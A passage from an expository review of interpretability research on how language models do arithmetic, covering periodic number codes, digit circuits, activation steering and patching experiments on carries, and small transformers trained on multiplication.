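The last row, for period 100, would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart in that row, compared with 36° for period 10, so the shorter periods help rule out 51 and 53. The last row also includes the carry from 7 + 5 without a separate step.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices of both operands, a and b, to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into output scores. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum fitted the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, as measured by the effect on the answer. The model still got 80% of its problems right when all but 1% of the neurons (the individual units inside MLPs) were set to their average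 activations. Modelling the inputs of the remaining neurons as waves in a, b and a + b preserved about three quarters of that performance.

The step that combines the two angles is missing. With period 10, 17 is the point (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 is (−1, 0). Adding the points gives (−1.31, −0.95), whose angle is 216°. That is halfway between the two angles and would stand for a 6. To get 72°, the network has to multiply coordinates, as in

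cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β = (−0.31) × (−1) − (−0.95) × 0 = 0.31

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something equivalent to rotation but couldn't isolate it. Their results show that the MLPs take in the operands as helices and output the sum as a helix, which many procedures other than rotation could do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that its gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the activation, may allow other methods.

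When GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum, the number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. If the model carried digits in a separate step that sometimes failed, answers that were 10 too low should be more common in sums that need a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, and instead attribute the errors to the step that reads the answer from the helix.

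### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models don't use a single procedure for arithmetic. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards. They ranked the neurons in those 16 layers by how much patching each one changed the answer, and found that the top 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for nearly correct behaviour.

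Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It contributes to 226 − 68 = 158, together with neurons that respond to other features of the problem, such as an even first operand. Each of these neurons slightly raises the score of 158, and fewer of them raise the score of any other number.

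For each operation, the researchers compared the problems that most activated each of the top 3,200 neurons with the problems that a list of rules would select. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 0.6, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules fitted a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules didn't. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

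This is good evidence that the neurons matter where their rules apply. It's much weaker evidence against rotation, because some of the rules are like "the result leaves remainder 2 after division by 5". A neuron that takes a wave with period 5 as input and is active only near its peak would match that rule exactly. Nikankin and colleagues see periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that rotation may be one method among several. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons together form an organised calculation, and sorting them one by one can't settle that.

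### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, a method described in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs that approximately reproduces their outputs but is easier to interpret. The replacement uses features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable property. For a given prompt, the graph links the input tokens, the active features and the output by how much each contributes to the next.

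For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit exactly. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a blog post about the paper, the second path includes a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5. Together, the two results give the answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range with the right last digit.

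This division of labour resembles the one between long and short waves in GPT-2 XL, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the two tasks largely to different types of component. The feature for 6 and 9 is also a narrow rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. It gives the same result as rotation, since 216° + 324° = 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for the digit 5. But a model that uses such features needs one for each of the 55 pairs of digits, or at least for groups of them, while rotation handles every pair the same way. A graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so researchers have to confirm the graph's links by intervening in the original model.

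### Separate neurons for each digit

In the 2025 paper *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether models use different neurons to calculate the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all without carries. For each neuron and digit position, they calculated a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron's activation differs a lot between digit pairs such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 3 but little between problems with the same pair. The neurons that score above a threshold form the circuit for that position. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the three circuits, though the circuits had little overlap.

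The researchers then transplanted the activations of one circuit. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the donor, replacing the units circuit's activations should give 573. The table shows how often, for addition problems, the model's preferred answer changed to exactly the intended number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
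| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures use the threshold that worked best for each circuit, so they are somewhat optimistic. Still, changes to the other digits were much less common, so the neurons do affect their own digit most. All three models can write a three-digit answer as one token, so their tokenizers don't force them to process each digit separately. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, the neurons were mainly sensitive to the hundreds digit, which it writes first. Baeumel and colleagues found no units circuit in that model.

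Carries are the hard case for separate digit circuits, because the tens digit then depends on the units. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units circuit's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the circuit passed on the carry, the answer should become 582, and otherwise 572. The probability of 572 rose the most, and that of 582 rose much less. A test with a carry from the tens to the hundreds gave the same pattern. They conclude that the model probably handles carries separately. However, they had selected the neurons on problems without carries, so they could easily have missed neurons that respond to one. The result shows that these circuits don't pass on the carry, but not where the model computes it. If the model represented the sum with a period of 100, that representation would automatically include the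 carry from the units to the tens.

Baeumel and colleagues also looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit and layer and found many narrow rules. For example, a neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. They suggest that such rules may be fragments of digit-by-digit calculation, though they based this on a small check by eye.

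### Six months after August

Researchers can test these accounts with questions such as "What month is six months after August?", where the sum appears in neither the question nor the answer. August is the eighth month, so a model could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February. It could also work directly with a circular representation of the twelve months, which earlier researchers had found in models' activations. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested which method Llama 3.1 8B uses for months, weekdays and hours. For intervals no longer than one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

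They used distributed alignment search to find subspaces for the starting month and the interval at the last token. Swaps in both subspaces worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18. Right after that MLP, swap accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swaps of the result began to work. They saw the same pattern in ordinary addition. The researchers could find the circle of months at the last token only from about layer 22, too late to carry out the addition.

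They then swapped the result between the two kinds of task. When they inserted the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. These swaps worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cycles. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the other direction, inserting the activation from "six months after August" into an addition made the model write 14 or sometimes 114. Counting 114 as correct, the model produced the expected sum in more than 60% of these swaps, and it never wrote a month.

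The model therefore uses the 14 as an intermediate value. Activations for sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers in the addition task, although both sums lead to September, so at this point the model hasn't yet reduced the sum to a month. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplanted activation still gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of swaps, so in those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

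The model represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even when the question is about a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on ordinary addition and used them to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits moved answers towards the intended ones, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that editing these features alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation.

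At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, perform most of the addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers, so the 28 may not include some neurons with long periods. Each of the 28 has one main period in both its activation and its output to the residual stream. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching them off makes the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

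These neurons also show how narrow rules can combine to represent an angle. In questions about hours, one neuron with period 5 multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. On its own, this neuron follows a rule like those Nikankin and colleagues described. But for "four hours after 18:00", the neurons of each period add vectors whose sum points to the angle for 22. At least for these questions, the rules are parts of an organised calculation, and the gated MLP performs the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J. In ordinary addition, each signal in every neuron depends on both operands, which makes the calculation harder to follow.

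These findings all come from one model, and other models may rely less on periodic codes. In Juan and colleagues' swaps, periodic directions recovered 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 but only 23% in Gemma4.

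## Steering a model along a direction

Steering means shifting an activation along a chosen direction while the model runs. Feucht and colleagues used a form of it to push a model's answer from July towards June. Swapping activations requires a donor problem that already contains the wanted value. With steering, we could in principle set the bracket in (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 to any number, as long as we know which direction represents it.

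### Adding, scaling and setting

The most common operation adds a multiple of a direction d to an activation h:

h ← h + αd

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give this as the general formula for steering. If d has length one, the projection of h on d rises by α, whatever it was before. The other basic operation multiplies the projection by a factor r:

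h ← h + (r − 1)(d · h)d

With r = 1 nothing changes, and with r = 0 the projection disappears.

Suppose the projection on d equals the value of the bracket. To turn 21 into 30, we can add 9 or scale by 30/21, which is about 1.43. In a problem whose bracket equals 10, the same addition gives 19 and the same scaling gives 14.3. If we want 30 in both problems, we have to set the projection to a fixed number m:

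h ← h + (m − d · h)d

In practice, the projection rarely equals the value. In the earlier example, the values 100, 200, 300 and 400 had projections of −3, −1, 0 and 4. Doubling the projection for 100 gives −6, which stands for a number smaller than 100, and scaling the projection for 300 has no effect because it is 0. Researchers therefore have to learn from examples how much to add or scale.

### What counts as success

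If we steer a model computing (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 so that its value for the bracket changes from 21 to 30, we can judge the result by several measures. The table lists them, starting with the weakest.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The answer moves the right way | Any answer above 49 |
| The answer takes the predicted value | 30 * 2 + 7 = 67 |
| Later steps update | 67 here, and 30 * 3 + 1 = 91 if the problem ends in * 3 + 1 |
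| Nothing else changes | In (4 + 17) * 2 + (3 + 5), the second bracket stays 8 and the answer is 30 * 2 + 8 = 68 |

A single answer of 67 could come from a push towards larger outputs that happens to produce the right number. We wouldn't expect such a push to also give 91 when the next step multiplies by 3. Answers that match the new 30 across different later steps are much better evidence that the model is calculating with it. All of these measures also need a comparison with random directions.

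### An operand in a small trained model

Matsumoto and colleagues used scaling to test the directions they had found with principal component analysis. Their example is 617 − (555 − 602) = 664, where b is 555. With H for the joined activations of all tokens in layer 3 and p for that layer's second component, they changed H to

H + (r − 1)(p · H)p

The paper calls this manipulating the model's "weights", by which it means projections on the components. The parameters learned in training, which "weights" usually refers to, stay the same.

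Varying r moved the answer between about 200 and 1,000. The problem is 617 − b + 602, which simplifies to 1,219 − b, so each answer implies a value of b. An answer of 1,000 implies b = 219, and setting b to 600 should give an answer of 619.

The wide range of answers isn't very informative by itself, because the model outputs a single number and any direction that feeds into that number could move it. An answer of 619 could also come from changing the 617 to 572, or from raising the bracket from −47 to −2. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore compared steering with real changes of b, running the problem with every b from 100 to 999 and recording the projection each one produced. If the direction represents b, the projection that makes the model answer 619 should match the projection produced when b really is 600.

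The two sets of projections had a correlation of 0.986, but R² was only 0.687. Scatter around the best straight line would alone have given an R² of 0.986², or 0.97, so the steered projections rose and fell with the real ones but had the wrong scale or offset. The typical error was 0.56 standard deviations, or about 145 in b if the projection grows evenly with b. Perhaps other directions still encoded the 555, so the steering had to push this one too far to compensate.

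For the layer-4 component, whose natural correlation with b was 0.81, the steered projections were very far from the real ones. R² was about −10,600, which means a typical error of more than 100 standard deviations. The correlation between steered and real projections was still 0.802, so the mismatch can't be seen from the correlation alone. The answer probably barely responded to this component, so changing the answer took enormous shifts in the component.

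The layer-3 result is decent evidence that the model uses that direction for b, but it comes from only one example, and some of the projections in the experiment lie outside the range that the model's own data produces.

### Pushing sums upwards

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tried steering a pretrained language model. They first trained probes on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to predict the logarithms of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The predictions correlated very highly with the true values from the first layer on, and MLP probes did not clearly outperform linear ones. But in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the actual number.

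Both results are possible because the numbers covered a wide range. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, the digit count alone can predict a number's logarithm with an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe's predictions depended mostly on length, but by layer 10 they followed the individual values much more closely.

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B as it added four-digit numbers. They took the weight vector of the probe for the model's own answer, scaled it to length one, and called it d. They then added 2d to the activations in six consecutive layers at every token the model generated. A trial counted as a success if the model wrote any number larger than its original answer. The best success rate was 73%, in layers 14 to 19, far above that of a baseline that pushed each activation along its own direction.

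For 5678 + 1234 = 6912, the answers 6913, 7912 and 69120 all count as successes under this measure. Randomly replacing every answer with a nearby number would succeed about half the time. The probe would have allowed a stricter test, at least for a change in one layer. If its weight vector w has length 0.5, adding 2d raises the predicted base-2 logarithm by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the answer should double to 13,824. The experiment shows that the direction affects the size of the output, but it doesn't show that the model calculates with a new number.

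Zhu and colleagues also found that the model doesn't always use the information probes can read from its activations. When the model was adding 5678 and 1234, a probe could read the number so far, 567, from the activation at the 7. They replaced that activation with the one from the same position in 9999. If later layers used the number so far, the model should have treated 5678 as 9998. It answered 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so the replacement changed only that digit. Probes could also read the full numbers at later words in the question, but replacing those activations had almost no effect, except at the last token.

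### Carries in Olmo 3

Steering a carry is a stricter test because changing a carry has an exact effect on the answer. In 352 + 416 = 768, no carry enters the tens column. If steering introduces one, the model should write 778, with only the tens digit changed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to produce such changes in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. Dalton compared the version trained on example responses, called SFT, with the final version, which was also trained on preferences between responses and rewards for correct answers.

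Dalton first trained linear probes on 2-, 4- and 6-digit additions. At the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers, the probes identified the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in the SFT version and 74% in the final version, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, accuracy was only 57% and 61%. The probes can therefore read the carries, but not very clearly. They had 4,096 weights and at most 192 training problems, so their directions may be imprecise.

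To steer the model, Dalton set the projection on the carry direction to the average for the opposite carry, at one token in layer 16 or 24, on 73 problems that both the SFT and final versions answered correctly. For comparison, Dalton also moved the activations the same distance along three random directions at right angles to the carry direction. The effect was measured as the log probability of the predicted answer minus that of the original answer. Steering along the carry direction changed this value by 0.004 more than steering along the random directions in the SFT version, and by 0.002 less in the final version. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

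Distributed alignment search did little better. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems with opposite carries into one column and tested it on 64 other pairs. The SFT version wrote the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of the test pairs, and the final version did so in 12.5%. The learned subspaces were far from selective, since they took up more than 2,100 of the 4,096 dimensions. In the SFT version, swapping the subspace left all the other digits intact in only 62.5% of cases, so it damaged them much more often than it changed the intended digit.

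Activation patching doesn't require finding the right direction. Dalton tried 31 layer boundaries and stretches of one, two and eight tokens on 16 problems, then tested the most promising combination on another 64 pairs, replacing the layer 27 activations at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation. The model never wrote the predicted answer, and the patch favoured the predicted digit over the original in only 42% of cases.

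Dalton split the model's written reasoning into short units, such as sentences and bullet points, and blocked the model's attention to one unit at a time while keeping the rest of the text fixed. A unit's importance was the largest resulting change in the predicted probabilities for a later unit or for the answer. Statements that apply a carry or break a number into its digits had higher importance in the final version than in the SFT version. Repetitions of the problem had low importance in both.

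High importance scores don't always mean better arithmetic. The version from the stage between these two also had high scores for carry statements, but its written reasoning didn't improve accuracy as much.

Dalton then let the model write a new continuation with the block still in place. Hiding only the statement that used a carry changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random unit. Also hiding the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding two random units. Apparently, the model can recover a carry from nearby text if it loses one mention of it. The double block also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry doesn't explain the whole effect.

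The model's written reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer even when it could answer correctly without it. On ten problems, both the SFT and final versions could answer correctly without written reasoning, but the SFT version's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. When given this faulty reasoning, the SFT version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version did so on seven.

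### A carry in the last layer of Qwen

Another experiment did change the digits a model wrote by steering along a carry direction. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, so the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. They recorded last-layer activations on 10,000 problems, just before the model wrote a digit in the middle of the answer. A linear probe on these activations identified the carry into that digit's column with 96.8% accuracy.

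One experiment used addition columns whose digits sum to a number ending in 3. Such a column gives a 3, 4 or 5 in the answer, depending on whether the carry into it is 0, 1 or 2. The steering direction was the average activation for a correct 5 with carry 2 minus the average for a correct 4 with carry 1, scaled to length one. Adding about 0.5 times this direction turned a typical 4 into a 5, and subtracting the same amount turned a typical 5 into a 4. When the model had wrongly written a 5 instead of a 4, subtracting only about 0.1 times the direction corrected it.

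Wen and colleagues conclude that a continuous carry direction controls the model's decision. But their direction leads from activations just before the model writes a 4 to activations just before it writes a 5. In the last layer, only the output step remains, so this shift would favour the 5 even if the activations contained no separate carry. Errors may have needed a smaller push simply because the 4 and the 5 were already close to a tie. To test the carry itself, the researchers would have to change it before the model combines it with the column's digits.

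Their account of the errors is still useful. They calculate an amount that measures how close the columns to the right come to producing the next carry. If the first column to the right adds up to 14 and the second to 11, the amount is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which gives a carry of 1. Off-by-one errors were common when this amount was near a whole number and rare when it was near a half. This pattern roughly fits a model that estimates the amount with a small random error (a standard deviation of 0.05) and then rounds down. If other models store carries this way, "carry 1" covers a range of activations, and steering towards their average is a crude way to set the carry.

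### An edit that later steps follow

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether later steps update. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves through a system with eight states and to write down the state after each move. One part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred. The other part, a single bit, also depends on their order, so it is hard to work out without following the sequence. The researchers used two versions of the system, based on the quaternion group and the eight-element dihedral group, with different rules for updating the bit.

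One experiment shifted the layer 12 activation at a state the model had written. The shift was the difference between the average activations for the two values of a bit in that state, restricted to 16 directions. The written text still showed the old bit. If the model calculates from the activation, it should apply the next move to the changed state. Among cases where the old and new states lead to different results, it did so 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral one. With shifts in 16 random directions, it did so about 2% of the time.

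When they kept the changed state but gave the model a different next move, the result changed to fit the new move, which a push towards one fixed output couldn't achieve. In another test, they inserted an activation from a real run in which the same state had been followed by a different result. In the quaternion version, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the result from the other run in only 20%. The main findings held in Mistral 7B. In the dihedral version, when the Qwen model wrote the states itself, the effect of a change persisted in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states.

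The arithmetic equivalent would be to let a model write "21", change the activation at that token to represent 30, and get 60 if the next step doubles the number or 90 if it triples it. Shih and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that steering can change a value a model calculates with. However, they had trained the model to write that value down, so their result doesn't show whether an unwritten value is just as easy to change.

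### Vectors much larger than natural changes

In the second half of the study, Shih and colleagues warn about steering that seems to work. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts for a task. One vector makes Qwen turn verbs into the past tense, and another makes Llama translate English words into Spanish. They shuffled the answers in the models' examples to make the task unclear, then tried to restore the correct behaviour with these vectors at the last token.

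The reference intervention replaced that token's activations, from a chosen layer onwards, with those from a prompt with correct examples. The table shows how much of the resulting gain other interventions achieved.

| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
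| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |

Natural size means the typical length of the difference between activations from the shuffled and the correct prompt. At full size, the steering vector was 77 times this length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. It changed the answer without producing anything like the model's normal activation for the task.

In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or a harmful one, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, the intended past-tense vector produced 54% of the reference gain, but three other vectors taken from tasks or prompts produced 61 to 67%, and a random one produced 18%. Without these comparisons, the 54% would have looked like evidence for a past-tense direction.

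It is less surprising that the natural activation failed at a single layer, because the chosen layers (7 and 8) are early. Information about the task may not have reached the last token by then, and later layers can still draw on the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task per model in this experiment, chosen because steering worked well on it.

### Following a curve

All these methods move activations in straight lines, but models often represent numbers on circles. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle with radius 1, 36 degrees apart, and we want to move from 0 to 4. The midpoint of the arc between them is the point for 2. If we move in a straight line instead, the midpoint is in the same direction from the centre but only 0.31 away from it, where no digit lies.

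Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore steer along the curve. They take the average activation for each answer and fit a smooth curve s through these points. For a start value k₀ with activation h₀ and an end value k₁ with activation h₁, the two paths are

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

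curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)k₀ + t k₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. On the straight line we average the activations, and on the curve we average the values and look up the activation that belongs to the result.

They tested both paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it often skipped the days in between, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. They also measured how much the predicted probabilities differed from those the model produces without steering.

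| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Lower numbers mean more natural outputs, and on average the curve was better by a factor of 2.8. The curve should have some advantage, because it uses the average activations of all the answers in between, while the straight line uses only those of its two ends. A test in the opposite direction is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the output change smoothly, without using the curve in the search. The activations they found were much closer to the curve than the straight line was, though they followed it less closely for ages than for the other tasks.

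*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem with steering along a straight line. It steers a model's numerical predictions from a bell curve with a mean of 300 towards a bell curve with a mean of 700. When the mean reaches 500, the predictions are too widely spread.

Steering along a curve can also help leave other properties unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the activations of a model that had learned from its prompt that some words form a 5 × 5 grid. They could change the row while keeping the column nearly the same by moving along one side of the grid.

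Following a curve helps less with changing an intermediate value than these results suggest, because the straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations. If we want to change 21 to 30 and know the average activation for 30, we can move directly to that average, and the shape of the path doesn't matter. A curve helps when we have few or no examples of the value we need, or when a straight push would overshoot the model's usual activations. These experiments also change the answer itself, shortly before the model writes it, so they don't test whether later steps update to match a changed intermediate value.

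### Why an edit can fail

When steering fails, the edit may have been in the wrong place. Gurnee and colleagues could change the 21 in Claude only around one depth. Dalton tried the probe directions in only two layers, and those tests could easily have missed a similar range of layers where steering works. The search for the patching experiment covered nearly all layers but never replaced more than eight tokens. The patch at layer 27 also cannot change what earlier layers have already passed on. A later token can still get the old carry from those layers, or from an earlier line of the written reasoning.

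A curved code is a less likely explanation for the failures on the carries. It could explain why steering along a single direction failed, but replacing the whole activation also failed, even though that would transfer a curved code. A code spread over many tokens or layers would explain both failures. Dalton mentions spread-out and non-linear codes as possibilities and notes that the results don't distinguish them from a poor choice of location or method.

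Unnatural activations are a bigger concern with large shifts. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that larger shifts take activations further from their usual region and so damage the output more. Large shifts may also activate directions that are idle in normal runs, as in Makelov and colleagues' objection to subspace swaps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these "hidden pathways". The function vectors, many times longer than any natural change, could well work this way. But this can't be the main reason for the failure with carries, because Dalton moved the projection only as far as its average for the opposite carry.

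The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't use a separate carry. A code with a period of 100, for example, doesn't need one. A probe could still read the carry, because the operands determine it. We would expect edits to the carry to fail in that case, but they would also fail if the model did use the carry and the edits were badly placed. A positive control that uses the same procedure to change an operand digit, in the same model and at the same places, would help to decide between these explanations. If that works but editing the carry doesn't, the method is probably sound and the model probably doesn't use a separate carry.

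## Small transformers trained on tasks with a known procedure

Dalton's edits to carries in Olmo 3 may have failed because they missed the carry or because the model doesn't use one. Questions like this are easier to settle in a small transformer trained from scratch on a single task. Researchers know at least one procedure that solves the task, so they know which intermediate values to look for. They generate all the training data themselves, so they can keep test problems out of it and break up regularities that would help the network guess. They can also trace most of what the network does, because it has only a few layers and heads.

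Experiments on small networks can show that a transformer is able to learn a certain procedure, and whether methods such as probing and patching would find it. They don't show how a large model solves the same task, because a language model learns arithmetic from text along with many other skills and may use a different procedure, or several at once. Even small transformers differ from one another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that they solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, known as Clock and Pizza.

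*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the classic example of a complete account. Its one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network represents each number by angles at five frequencies. Its attention and MLP then multiply sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. The output matrix scores each candidate answer c using terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the frequency. These terms are all largest when c is correct. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss (the error in the predicted probabilities), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The account also explains "grokking", a sudden jump in test accuracy long after the network has memorised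 its training problems. The network built the circular method gradually while test accuracy was still low, and the jump came as it discarded the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues caution that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

### The running sum in a multiplication

Multiplying numbers with several digits takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that multiply two four-digit numbers. The networks have two layers with four attention heads each, and they read and write numbers with the units digit first, so they can produce the answer in the same order as we do on paper.

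Let a₀ be the units digit of the first number, a₁ its tens digit and so on, and likewise for b. Column k of the product collects every aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry r from the column before:

running sum: ĉ(k) = Σ aᵢbⱼ + r(k − 1)

digit written: c(k) = ĉ(k) mod 10

carry passed on: r(k) = ĉ(k) / 10, rounded down

For 34 × 27 = 918, this gives:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
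|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 × 7 = 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 2 + 3 × 7 = 29 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The running sum is a natural intermediate value to look for because it determines both the digit and the carry. With four-digit numbers, the thousands column is the sum of four products and a carry that depends on six more.

After ordinary training on problems and answers, the network got only about 1% of the products completely right, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written steps between the problem and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps until only the problem and the answer remained, so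 the network had to take over the calculation gradually.

To compare the two networks, Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed. The middle answer digits responded to all the operand digits they depend on in the successful network, but only to some of them in the failed one. The researchers then trained a linear regression probe for each running sum on the second-layer activation between the attention step and the MLP. The probes' average error was much smaller in the successful network.

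This doesn't establish that the network has computed the running sums. As with single products, a linear probe can predict them quite well from the digits alone, so its error would fall even if the network only collected the right digits at the right position. We also can't tell from the average error whether the network rounds its carries down. Without rounding, the running sum for the tens column in the example would be 29 + 2.8 = 31.8 instead of 31. Wen and colleagues propose a similar continuous amount for carries in Qwen.

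The attention patterns suggest how the network combines the products of digits. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and different positions store different pairs. The hundreds digit depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the carry. At the position of b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. The position of b₀ supplies a₂ and b₀. The second layer then attends to these positions and to others that hold the pairs for the carry. Bai and colleagues call this a tree in which the network caches partial products and retrieves them later.

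They also say the heads form the products, which goes too far. A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, αA + (1 − α)B, which contains both digits but isn't their product. The multiplication more likely happens in an MLP, which could use the two digits as inputs.

In the last layer of the successful network, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 reproduce this layer almost perfectly (median R² of 0.99), much like the periodic codes in pretrained models. For the digit vectors at the input, R² is 0.84, which is less impressive than it sounds because six terms fitted to ten random values would reach about 0.56 on average.

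### Teaching the network the running sum

During ordinary training, the network quickly learns the two lowest digits of the answer and the highest one. It learns the hundreds digit later but never learns the four digits from the thousands to the millions. At that point, only learning those four could reduce the loss further, but the loss stops falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to its weights can't improve. To get the middle digits right, it would have to gather many digit pairs at once, and adding just one more may not help much.

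If the running sum is what the network lacks, then training it to make that sum readable should help. The researchers attached a linear regression to the outputs of two attention heads in the second layer and added its squared error to the usual loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − ĉ)²

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term added, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on any written steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also drew on all the necessary digits at once, so this network probably uses a slightly different method from the one trained with implicit chain of thought.

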